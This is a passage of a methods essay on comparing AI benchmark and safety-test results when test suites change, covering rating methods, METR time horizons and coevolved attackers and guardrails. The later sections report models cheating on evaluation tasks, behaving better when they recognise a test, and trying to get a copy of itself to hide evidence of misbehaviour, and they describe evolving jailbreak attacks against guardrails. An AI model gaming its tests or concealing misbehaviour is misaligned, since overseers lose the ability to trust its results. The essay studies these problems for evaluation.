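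These ratings suit changing opponents well because two players who never met can be compared through opponents they have in common. The table of results can therefore be mostly empty. Only differences between ratings matter, so someone has to fix one point on the scale. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, for example, fixes the rating of GPT-5.5 at medium effort at 1,000 on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work.

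The weakness is that a rating gives each player just one number. Suppose rock, paper and scissors play each other equally often. The best Bradley–Terry fit makes each player's expected number of wins equal its actual number. Each player wins half its games, so the fit gives all three equal ratings and predicts 50% for every match. But the outcome of every match is certain, so all three predictions are wrong.

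Adding copies of a player makes this worse. If a second scissors player joins, rock wins two of its three pairings and paper wins only one. The best fit then puts rock about 183 Elo points above paper, which implies that rock beats paper 74% of the time, although rock always loses to paper. The second scissors player raised rock's rating without any change in how rock plays.

### Nash averaging

In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) proposed a score that is not supposed to change when copies of a test or opponent are added. They worried that the growing number of benchmarks made deliberate or accidental cherry-picking more likely, and wanted to let evaluators include every available task without harm.

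Nash averaging treats evaluation as a game. One player picks a system and wants it to pass, and the other picks a test and wants the system to fail. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing how often they make each choice. A system's score is its average result, with each test weighted by how often the second player picks it at equilibrium. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly.

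Applied to the example matrix, it gives these results:

| Systems and tests included | Weights on the tests | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 and M2, version 1 | t4 100% | 0% | 0% | – |
| All three, version 1 | t1 50%, t4 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All three, version 1 with t4 twice | t1 50%, each t4 25% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All three, version 2 | 20% each | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| All three, version 2 with t5 twice | 16.7% each | 17% | 50% | 100% |

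On version 1, the second copy of t4 changes nothing, because the copies share the weight that t4 had alone. Similarly, in rock, paper, scissors, a second scissors player would share the weight of the first, and all three moves would stay tied.

But the method ignores t2 and t3 on version 1, so M1 ties with M2 even though M2 dominates M1. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) makes the more general criticism that the method may judge agents on just a few tasks even when plenty of data is available. It adds that if copies of a task have no effect, evaluators can't give important tasks more weight by copying them.

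The invariance is also incomplete. M3 passes every test in version 2, so the second player can't make it fail, and every mixture of tests is an equilibrium. The rule for choosing among equilibria then gives all the tests equal weight, so the score becomes an ordinary average again. Adding a copy of t5 therefore lowers M2's score from 60% to 50%.

Nash averages are also a poor measure of progress over time. M2's score on version 1 rises from 0% to 50% when M3 joins the comparison, even though neither M2 nor the tests have changed. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) proposes a clone-invariant rating for a wider class of games. It notes that an earlier extension of Nash averaging to more than two players does not guarantee clone invariance.

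### Linking versions through anchor tests

Examination boards have long compared candidates who sat different papers, often by keeping some questions the same. Similarly, anchor tests, which appear in both versions of a test suite, allow results from the two versions to be put on one scale, using a statistical model of how results depend on ability and difficulty.

In the simplest such model, the one-parameter item response model, system s passes test t with probability

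1 / (1 + exp(bₜ − θₛ)),

where θₛ is the system's ability and bₜ is the test's difficulty. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with tests as the opponents. If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%, and if ability is higher by 1, it is 73%.

Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Each version's scale therefore has an arbitrary zero, often the average difficulty of its tests. If version 2 contains harder tests, its zero will be at a higher difficulty, and the unchanged anchors will look easier.

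Suppose the anchors have an average difficulty of 0.0 on version 1's scale and −0.4 on version 2's. They are the same tests, so the difference must come from the scales. Adding 0.4 to every ability and difficulty from version 2 puts them on version 1's scale. A new release with an ability of 1.5 on version 2 then has 1.9, which is 0.3 higher than a predecessor with 1.6 on version 1. Without the adjustment, the new release would look worse than its predecessor.

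This depends on two assumptions. One is that the anchors are as difficult as before. The invented anchors in this table have the same version 2 average in both scenarios, but only the first scenario supports a shift of 0.4.

| Anchor | Version 1 | Version 2, scale has moved | Version 2, one anchor has leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −1.0 | −1.4 | −1.0 |
| b | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| c | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
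| d | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| Average | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

In the last column, three anchors show no shift. The fourth has become much easier, perhaps because its answer entered the models' training data. The correct shift is 0, so adding 0.4 would overstate the ability of every new release. Evaluators can find and drop such an anchor by comparing each anchor's shift with the others.

This method can't detect a leak if all the anchors leaked together. Rerunning an old system on version 2 is a separate check, because its weights are fixed and it cannot have learned the leaked answers. If its ability on the linked scale is higher than before, the link is faulty.

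The other assumption is that all the tests measure one underlying ability. If the anchors are coding tasks and the new tests are about chemistry, a shift calculated from coding results is of little use for measuring progress in chemistry. The assumption also hides trade-offs. When two systems take the same tests, their ability scores in this model depend only on how many they pass, so M2 and M3 have equal ability on version 1. That they pass different tests shows up only in the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted results, and most people who quote an ability score never see those.

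### Linking many benchmarks at once

Benchmarks can also be linked without designated anchors if enough models have taken more than one of them. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index does this. According to *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026), its underlying method uses an incomplete table of scores to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and discrimination. Discrimination is how steeply a benchmark's scores rise with capability. Including it makes the scale's unit arbitrary as well as its zero, so linking two separately fitted versions requires both rescaling and shifting one of them.

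Lin and Lin use a similar model, with an expected score on benchmark i of

fᵢ(θ) = Φ(aᵢ(θ − bᵢ)),

where aᵢ is discrimination, bᵢ is difficulty and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They add a weighting rule that makes benchmarks with similar descriptions share their influence. If a benchmark and its exact copies resemble nothing else in the collection, they have the weight of one benchmark between them.

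The test of the method used 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. These scores fill only about 10% of the model-by-benchmark table, so many pairs of models would share few tests on which to check dominance.

Lin and Lin tested whether more benchmarks help by comparing a curated set of ten with the full collection, using the same models for both. They withheld whole families of related benchmarks, then checked how well the overall ranking matched the order of the models on the withheld benchmarks. They ran a strict comparison, which required at least three curated scores per model, and a broad one, which required at least one.

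| Average rank correlation with withheld benchmarks | Curated set | Full collection |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of Benchmarks, strict | 0.804 | 0.839 |
| Equal weights, strict | 0.804 | 0.840 |
| Balance of Benchmarks, broad | 0.765 | 0.802 |
| Equal weights, broad | 0.765 | 0.799 |

The full collection gave better predictions in every row, but the new weighting rule contributed almost nothing to the gain. Part of the gain may come from differences in how developers ran the tests. When Lin and Lin removed 38 benchmarks with such unresolved differences, the gain fell to 0.024 and was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

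The weighting rule reduced the effect of duplicate benchmarks. Lin and Lin added four copies of each of eight benchmarks, one benchmark at a time. On average, models moved 5.9 places in a ranking by standardized averages, 1.95 places with response curves and equal weights, and 0.63 places with the new weights, though one model still moved 44 places.

When only a quarter of the models that reported the original also reported the copies, the new weights did slightly worse than equal weights, with movement of 0.76 places compared with 0.68. A model that reports the original but not the copies gets only part of the weight meant for the group. Calculating each model's weights from only the benchmarks it reports reduced the movement to 0.15 places.

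Response curves can still use a benchmark that is too easy to separate the leading models, because it may separate weaker ones. They can't recover the missing information about the leading models, though. With aᵢ = 1, a rise from 50% to 52% corresponds to a gain of 0.05 in ability, while a rise from 97% to 99% corresponds to 0.45. On a benchmark with 500 independent questions, the standard error of an ability estimate is about 0.06 at a score of 50% and 0.13 at 98%. Near the ceiling, a repeat run can therefore give a noticeably different ability estimate even if the score hardly changes, and a perfect score gives no finite estimate. To rank the strongest models reliably, an index needs benchmarks with questions that those models still often get wrong.

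### The Artificial Analysis index in September 2026

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of about ten evaluations, is an example of a score whose test suite changes without such a link. Artificial Analysis changed the evaluations twice within days of September 3, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2 of its index on September 4. The update removed GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that leading models had saturated, and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long documents. The company had held back updates to keep the index stable during recent model launches. It then introduced version 4.3, which includes a harder edition of Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a computer terminal, and replaces a banking test with a new test of business software.

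| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 51 | −12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 50 | −12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 | −8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 | −14 |

The figures for version 4.1.1 come from OpenAI, which listed each model's best score at any effort setting when it launched Astra. One of them, the score for Opus 5, can be checked against the index's announcement of that version, in which Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a 63. The figures for version 4.3 come from Artificial Analysis itself.

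Astra's fall from 61 to 53 doesn't mean it got worse. But no single correction would convert the old scores to the new ones, because the differences range from 8 to 14 points. The order also changed, with Astra moving from fourth of these five models on the old version to a tie for first on the new one.

The measured progress from Sol to Astra changed even more. Astra led Sol by 0.3 points on version 4.1.1, 4 points on version 4.2 and 6 points on version 4.3. The index would therefore show OpenAI's models improving 20 times as fast on version 4.3 as on version 4.1.1.

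The weights help explain this. Astra scored about 45 Elo points below Sol on GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional tasks, according to a breakdown that Artificial Analysis (2026) published on September 9. By the standard Elo formula, Astra would win about 44% of comparisons with Sol. The test had 20% of the weight in version 4.1, as Artificial Analysis (2026) listed in June, but only 10% in version 4.3. Version 5.0 removed it from the index in October. Neither Astra nor Sol dominates the other on the evaluations in version 4.3, but in the single score, Astra's gains elsewhere hide its loss on GDPval-AA v2.

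After a revision, Artificial Analysis restates its published results on the new version, so current scores can be compared with each other. But comparing a current score with one quoted earlier can mislead. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, Astra scores 57 on version 5, four points more than on version 4.3. When version 4.0 replaced its predecessor in January 2026, the top scores fell from 73 to 50 or below, VentureBeat reported. In his gallery of models, Raschka keeps the totals from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 in separate fields to avoid mixing them.

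Three tests could serve as anchors between versions 4.1.1 and 4.3 of the index: Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions), CritPt (physics problems) and AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge and hallucination). The version history lists no changes to them between those versions apart from their weights, and together they have 35% of the weight in version 4.3. But they can link the two versions only if progress on them matches progress on the rest of the index, and Astra's mixed results are a reason to doubt that.

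### What each method allows

| Method | Ranks every pair | Measures a rate across versions | Works with missing results | A loss on one test is visible | Copies of a test matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Elo and Bradley–Terry | Yes | If opponents overlap and there are no cycles | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nash averaging | Yes, with many ties | No | No | No | Only with several equilibria |
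| Linked response curves | Yes | If there is one ability and the anchors are stable | Yes | Only in the residuals | Yes, unless weights correct for them |
| Pareto dominance | No | Not directly | Only on tests both systems took | Yes | No |

A method that "ranks every pair" treats tied systems as equal. Dominance is the only method here that distinguishes two systems with the same results from two systems with different strengths.

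The table also shows the main objection to dominance, that it gives no rate of progress. A list of non-dominated models doesn't show whether models improved faster this year than last. Forecasters need such rates, and measures like the time horizons of the evaluation organization METR attract interest in large part because they provide them. The next section covers METR's change of task suite.

A single score can give a rate of progress, but that rate is less reliable than it looks. Suppose three yearly releases have abilities of 0, 1 and 2 on a linked scale, so progress looks steady. Replacing every ability θ with exp(θ), and adjusting the response curves to match, leaves every predicted test result unchanged. The abilities are now 1, 2.7 and 7.4, and progress seems to accelerate. The releases are in the same order on both scales, but whether progress is speeding up depends on the shape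 of curve the analyst assumed.

Dominance supports a different kind of rate, in which evaluators freeze a set of tests and count how many each release gains and loses. On the six example tests, M2 gains two tests over M1 and loses none, while M3 gains two over M2 and loses one. Like averages, these counts depend on duplicate tests. If evaluators merge the tests with identical results, M2 gains one test and loses none, and M3 gains one and loses one.

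Another option is to measure how long it takes for some new release to dominate an old one on the frozen tests. If this took 12 months for one year's models and six months for the next year's, progress on those tests has sped up, and we can conclude this without a unit of ability. On a large suite, no new release may ever dominate an old one, because losing a single test prevents this. An evaluator who needs a forecast will therefore still want a linked score, and can publish each release's losses next to it.

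## How safety test suites change and what their results can show

A difference in scores between an old model and a new one may have causes other than the models themselves. The maintainers may have revised the tests or the scoring. The tests may have leaked into training data or become saturated, meaning that strong models pass nearly all of them. Attackers may also have adapted to a defence. METR has published enough results from before and after its own changes to separate some of these effects.

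### A new task suite on an old scale

METR gives AI models tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each would take a skilled human. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that it succeeds half the time. If h is the horizon and t is a task's human time, the predicted probability of success is

1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ),

where β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is one of the response curves from the previous section, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. But METR takes the difficulties from human times instead of estimating them from the models' results. In principle, it can therefore put a new suite on the old scale without any anchor tests.

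METR prioritizes evaluations used to assess the risks of autonomous AI, so errors in the time horizon matter for safety decisions. METR (2026) warned that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. Readers also often mistake the horizon for the length of time a model can work on its own.

A week later METR (2026) introduced Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks to the suite and removed 15, enlarging it from 170 tasks to 228. METR also updated 53 tasks and moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework. To separate the effects of changing the tasks and changing the software, METR ran several models on the old tasks with the new software.

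| 50% horizon in minutes | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | 320 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | – | 214 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 121 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 60 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | – | 3.6 |

The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, although the model had not changed. The new software accounts for a fall of 19 minutes and the new tasks for a rise of 50, though chance could explain much of either. The 95% confidence interval for the new estimate runs from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes.

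Comparing results task by task revealed more about the software's effect than comparing horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes with the new software, but METR found no significant difference in its task-by-task results. METR did find a significant difference for o3 and GPT-4o, which both did slightly better with the old software. Only three tasks showed a significant difference across models, and chance alone could produce more than that in a suite of this size.

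The models in the table stayed in the same order, but the gaps between them changed. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old version and 1.5 times on the new one. Older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it considers an acceptable tradeoff for a better suite.

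The time humans take to complete a task is an imperfect link between versions of the suite. METR calls it a very imperfect proxy for how difficult the task is for a model. The new suite has 31 tasks that take humans eight hours or more, and METR had measured times for only 5 of them. It relied on estimates for the rest.

Of the 53 tasks METR updated, 13 received only a new human completion time, which affects a model's time horizon but not whether it passed the task. With the 102 tasks that METR did not change, this leaves 115 tasks with the same definition in both versions. If a new model does worse than an old one on any of these, it cannot dominate the old one on either version.

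For many old models, those 115 tasks are the only ones available for comparison. METR re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models that had them on the old suite. Of the rest, some were no longer publicly available, some would have needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools, and others had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. METR has published the data for both versions of the suite, so other researchers can compare models task by task, but comparisons with an old model that METR never reran also reflect the change in software.

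METR has continued to revise its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a new round of evaluations in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks would take humans far longer than those in the original suite, and some are more open-ended.

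### The same results, analysed again

A score can change even if every test and result stays the same. In March 2026, METR (2026) explained that its curve-fitting procedure had mistakenly included a penalty on β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The outcome matrix did not change, so the correction could not have affected which models dominate others.

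The mistake had this effect on strong models because the suite contains no tasks longer than 30 hours. A model's results on short tasks help determine how shallow its curve is, and a shallow curve stays high on long tasks, where there are few results to lower it.

METR demonstrated this with an experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. It altered the data so that the model passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, and left the other results unchanged. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The altered results dominate the real ones, because they are better on some tasks and worse on none, but they get a lower score. An average over the tasks would have risen, as it does whenever one result improves and none gets worse.

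The 50% horizon fell because the altered model's steeper curve crosses the 50% line earlier, not because the model would be worse at long tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which METR predicts success four times out of five, almost doubled to more than two hours. Anyone who compares two releases by their 50% horizons alone could conclude that the better one had regressed, a mistake they could avoid by checking for dominance first.

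### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Some revisions change what counts as a pass. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Its estimate of the model's time horizon varied greatly depending on how it treated those attempts.

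| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Excluding the attempts removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model. METR judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models, but based this on the general trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

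Dominance can show when the choice of rule matters, though not which rule is right. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure gives Sol its lowest possible results. If Sol still dominates an older model under this rule, it also dominates that model under the other two, provided the older model's results stay the same. A claim that the older model dominates Sol must hold when Sol's cheating attempts count as successes. If neither claim holds under its stricter rule, evaluators can list the tasks on which the answer depends.

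METR believes that the prompts in its software and the exact wording of the instructions also affect how often a model cheats. A suite version therefore has to include the prompts and the procedure for detecting cheating, as well as the rule. In METR's procedure, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide whether to rescore them. If reviewers search a new model's runs more thoroughly than an old model's, the new model may score lower only because of the search.

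### Saturated tasks and public tasks

Time Horizon 1.1 had 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, but within months the best models could do many of them. The Decoder reported that only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Understanding AI attributes this wide range to the model having solved some of the suite's hardest problems. METR can estimate a model's horizon precisely only if the suite has both tasks the model passes and tasks it fails.

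Errors in the human times add to the uncertainty. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. The longest tasks in the suite are therefore likely to include many whose length METR overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction of 60% or none at all. These errors don't affect dominance, which doesn't use human times, but forecasting a horizon requires those times.

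To see whether public tasks had distorted the horizons, METR recalculated them without the 34 tasks whose statements and solutions anyone can read. For most models the 50% horizon changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but for Opus 4.6 it fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

One would expect such a fall if the answers had leaked into Opus 4.6's training data, but METR thought a less worrying explanation was more likely. It compared Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 on the six public tasks that Opus 4.5 did not always pass.

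| Public task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Local research | 0% | 0% |
| Symbolic regression | 0% | 83% |
| Training a small chat model | 0% | 100% |
| Speeding up inference in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Small-scale scaling law | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing an embedding | 50% | 100% |

The last four are from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and account for almost all of the difference. They reward optimization, which Opus 4.6 also does well elsewhere. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. METR suspects the fall mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon near the edge of the suite.

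Opus 4.6 dominates Opus 4.5 on these six tasks, but this is little evidence about the public tasks as a whole. METR's list leaves out the tasks that Opus 4.5 always passed, which are the only ones where Opus 4.6 could have done worse. The results alone also can't show whether there was a leak, because a model that has memorized an answer and one that can work it out both pass.

Unlike METR, whose suite changes, the UK AI Security Institute ran successive models in 2026 on the same 32-step attack exercise in a simulated network. If the run settings also stay the same, a later model cannot be getting further because the tests were revised. But where a model has to complete the steps in order, each step is a harder test than the one before, and the exercise forms a single axis, which cannot reveal a trade-off between abilities. The result also doesn't show whether a model that stops at step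 10 has the skills for step 20.

### Training against attackers that adapt

When a developer trains attackers and defenders together, each side's test changes as the other side learns. In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained one population of models to hide known types of weakness in computer code and another to find them. They note that the defenders' training reward keeps rising when the attackers stop improving, so a rising reward doesn't show whether the defenders have made real progress or the attackers have stalled. This is the reverse of the Red Queen effect, where both sides improve and the score stays level.

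Pahwa and colleagues therefore measured progress against an attacker that took no part in training and against earlier opponents. The resulting defenders did better on unfamiliar applications than models trained on a fixed set of examples. The same method also made jailbreaks (attempts to make a model give responses it should refuse) succeed less often than they did against an established guard model.

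Their experiments also support comparing systems on shared tests. During training, they compared each model with others that had faced the same task and opponents. This raised the reviewers' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on vulnerable and clean code) by 2.3 percentage points over training that compared models across different conditions. The benefit came from removing differences in difficulty that would otherwise look like differences in skill.

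Still, the method is not a Pareto archive, because every 50 rounds Pahwa and colleagues remove the model with the lowest combination of average rating and diversity. The diversity term helps protect unusual models, but they may still remove the only model that can stop some old attack if its average rating is low. The tests against earlier opponents could reveal that loss afterwards but would not prevent it.

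### Raj and Deb's proposal

*Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* (Raj and Deb, 2026) is the most direct proposal for applying coevolution to AI safety. Raj and Deb object that most safety evaluations run a fixed set of jailbreaks against a fixed model once, although real attackers keep adapting. They want to evolve two populations against each other, one of attack strategies and one of guardrails such as classifiers and refusal policies. Their article is a position paper that adapts a method from simulated wargames and includes no experiment with a language model.

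The method would work as follows.

1. Every attacker plays every guardrail, which gives a full outcome matrix.
2. Each match produces several results instead of one. An attacker tries to get a forbidden response and to avoid detection. A guardrail tries to block such responses without refusing harmless requests.
3. The method combines each candidate's results over all its opponents, separately for each objective.
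4. One population evolves for a number of generations, guided by Pareto dominance on these objectives, while the other stays fixed. Then they switch.

Because of the third step, Raj and Deb's Pareto front is over criteria, whereas in Ficici and Pollack's Pareto coevolution it is over tests. Suppose an old guardrail stops attack 1 in 90% of attempts and attack 2 in 50%, while a new one stops them in 60% and 90%. If both answer harmless requests equally often, the new guardrail dominates the old one on the two criteria, because it blocks 75% of attempts on average instead of 70%. If the attacks are compared separately, neither guardrail dominates, because the new one is better against attack 2 but much worse against attack 1.

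Researchers don't have to discard this information. The method already collects the result of every match on every objective, so they could check dominance attack by attack without running more matches. With many attackers, dominance would probably be too rare to guide selection, but researchers could still use the check to report which attacks a new guardrail handles worse.

Raj and Deb also suggest measuring how much each side loses to competitive pressure. They use the hypervolume of a population, which is the volume of the region that its non-dominated solutions dominate. With two objectives it is an area. Take two invented guardrails:

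| Guardrail | Attacks blocked | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80% | 70% |
| Lenient | 50% | 90% |

Measured from zero on both objectives, the strict guardrail dominates a rectangle with an area of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The lenient one adds a strip of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, for a total of 0.66. Now suppose that, with nobody trying to evade it, the best guardrail would block every forbidden response and answer 90% of harmless requests, an area of 0.90. The measure, which Raj and Deb call movement, is the difference:

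movement = hypervolume without competitive pressure − hypervolume under it = 0.90 − 0.66 = 0.24.

The attackers' value without pressure is their value against an undefended model. If that is 0.80 and their value against the guardrails is 0.30, their movement is 0.50. They have then lost more than the defenders, which Raj and Deb would take as a sign that the contest favours the defence.

Movement would help show how much a guardrail hinders its users as well as its attackers. As a measure of progress over time, it has the same weakness as any score against current opponents. Researchers would need a generation table to tell whether a fall in the defenders' movement came from better guardrails or weaker attackers. Unlike dominance, hypervolume also depends on the scale of each objective.

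The formula also assumes that the two populations reach an equilibrium. Raj and Deb acknowledge that nobody knows whether alternating evolution still reaches one with many independent groups of attackers and defenders. Filling in the full matrix takes a lot of computation, too. With 100 attackers and 50 guardrails, each generation takes 5,000 matches, and each match requires calls to a language model instead of a quick step in a simulator. Raj and Deb expect that researchers will have to predict some results or play only a sample of opponents. Sampling would reduce the number of calls, but it might leave out the only match that distinguishes two guardrails.

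A method for evolving strong attacks produces attacks that people could misuse, so Raj and Deb recommend restricting access to the attackers and reporting how well the defenders withstand attacks. An outcome matrix suits this policy because evaluators can identify each attack only by a number and publish just the results. Outsiders could then check every claim of dominance, but not whether an individual attack is a fair test.

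### Archives in safety testing

Researchers already use Pareto fronts and archives in AI safety, but mostly for purposes other than preserving tests. In the multi-objective work that Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) survey in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, the objectives are criteria such as robustness and accuracy, or how effective an attack is and how hard it is to notice. The non-dominated set then gives a developer several compromises to choose from, but it doesn't show whether a new system still resists every attack that the old one resisted.

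The archives most similar to those in earlier sections come from quality-diversity search, which divides candidates into niches by behaviour and keeps strong candidates in each. Researchers have used it to collect prompts that reveal different kinds of failure in a model. Dong and colleagues distinguish this diversity of behaviour from trade-offs between objectives, because a population can have one without the other.

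Niches protect a rare type of attack from competition with common ones, much as DELPHI's parent rule protects a test that is temporarily useless. But if an archive keeps only the attack in each niche that scores highest against the current model, it can lose an older attack that exposed a weakness in an earlier model. If that weakness returns, the archive may no longer contain a test for it. IPCA avoids this by never discarding a stored test. This is more practical for a safety suite than for a long coevolutionary run, because old prompts take little space to store and evaluators can run them only on new releases, although running and grading them each time still takes work.

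### When a model knows that it is being tested

Every comparison of safety results relies on the interaction requirement. Under this requirement, two systems get different results on a test only if they differ in some real quality, and every such difference shows up on some test. A model that can tell when it is being tested can violate both parts. It may behave better on a safety test than it would in use, or do worse on a capability test than it could.

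Suppose release M3 recognizes every test of a certain kind and behaves well on them, but is no safer in use than M2. M3 will then appear to dominate M2, and adding more tests of the same kind would not correct this. Anchor tests don't help either, because the fault is in how M3 responds to being tested, while the anchors and the old releases' results on them are unchanged.

METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol showed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the evaluation environment, but did not report how often this happened or how much it affected the results, so nobody can correct the scores for it. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

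METR nevertheless found Sol's overt cheating somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour, which suggests that it would also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A dominance report would count such a model as an improvement on every test where the misbehaviour had disappeared, whether the model behaved better or had only learned to avoid detection. METR says that evaluators cannot tell which is true by testing a model before release. They would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

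Evaluators can check whether a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested by giving it the same task in two forms, one that is obviously a test and one that resembles ordinary use. If the results differ, awareness probably matters. If they don't, the model may still have recognized both forms as tests. Records of real use are harder for a model to treat as a test, and OpenAI's monitoring of its internal deployments revealed incidents. But two models rarely face the same situations in use, so these records don't provide the shared test results needed for an outcome matrix.

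Grading errors break the requirement more simply, and METR's revision gives an idea of how common they can be. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR removed 15 of its 170 original tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, about a third of the suite in total, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or models could easily exploit the task. Some of these tasks may still have given correct results, but one wrong result can be enough to block a claim of dominance.

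Open-ended tasks will make grading harder to check, because they often lack an answer that software can verify. In one of METR's new tasks, models designed AI evaluations. METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. If they call a later model's design useful, the model may have improved or the researchers may have relaxed their standards. To help distinguish these explanations, the same researchers could grade the old and new designs together without knowing which model produced each.

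## A worked dominance report for a revised safety suite

Suppose a developer replaces an AI system in the same year that the maintainers of its safety suite revise the tests. All the numbers here are invented. The tests come in six groups, a to f, each covering one kind of dangerous situation. A system gets 200 trials per group, and its score is the share it fails, so lower is better. Version 1 of the suite contains groups a to d. For version 2, the maintainers drop a and b, on which the old system rarely failed, and add e and f.

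| Group | Suite version | Failures, old system | Failures, new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 4 | 18 |
| b | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| c | 1 and 2 | 20 | 8 |
| d | 1 and 2 | 30 | 12 |
| e | 2 | 60 | 20 |
| f | 2 | 50 | 48 |

### Two published figures and two missing ones

The developer published a failure rate of 7.5% for the old system on version 1 and now publishes 11% for the new system on version 2. Readers who see only these two figures will probably conclude that the system has become less safe. To check this, someone has to run the new system on a and b and the old system on e and f, which takes 800 more trials.

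| Average failure rate | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 7.5% | 20% |
| New system | 5.4% | 11% |

The new system has the lower rate on both versions. The published rise of 3.5 points combines the change of system with the change of tests. Moving the old system to version 2 raises the rate by 12.5 points, and replacing it with the new system then lowers the rate by 9. In the other order, the new system lowers the rate by only 2.1 points, and the new tests then raise it by 5.6. The size of the improvement depends on the version, and the averages are no basis for preferring either one.

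The failure rate in group a rose from 2% to 9%, but neither average shows this. On version 1, 31 fewer failures in the other three groups more than offset the 14 extra failures in a. Version 2 no longer contains a, and the new system has a lower failure rate in every group in that version, so by the raw rates it dominates the old one.

Real successors also get worse in places. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared nine pairs of old and new models on the same scenarios. The violation rate fell in five pairs and rose in four, although the paper bases its claim of regression mainly on two of them, from the Grok and GPT families. *Alteron* (2026) describes a tool that checks for regressions between versions of text classifiers. In a pilot with 81 comparisons, the tool flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block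 a release.

### One evaluation context

The two published figures violate a condition that Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, set for any comparison. They test language models on business tasks such as database migration, but the condition applies just as well to safety tests. Two measurements are comparable only if they share

- the attribute measured,
- the dataset version, and
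- the evaluation context, which includes the grader, the scoring rules, the versions of the scoring software and any other settings that should stay constant.

Evaluators declare in advance what may differ between measurements, such as the model. Two measurements are comparable only if everything else is the same, so measurements fall into separate classes. A ranking or Pareto front is meaningful only within one class. A new dataset version or an upgrade to the scoring software starts a new class.

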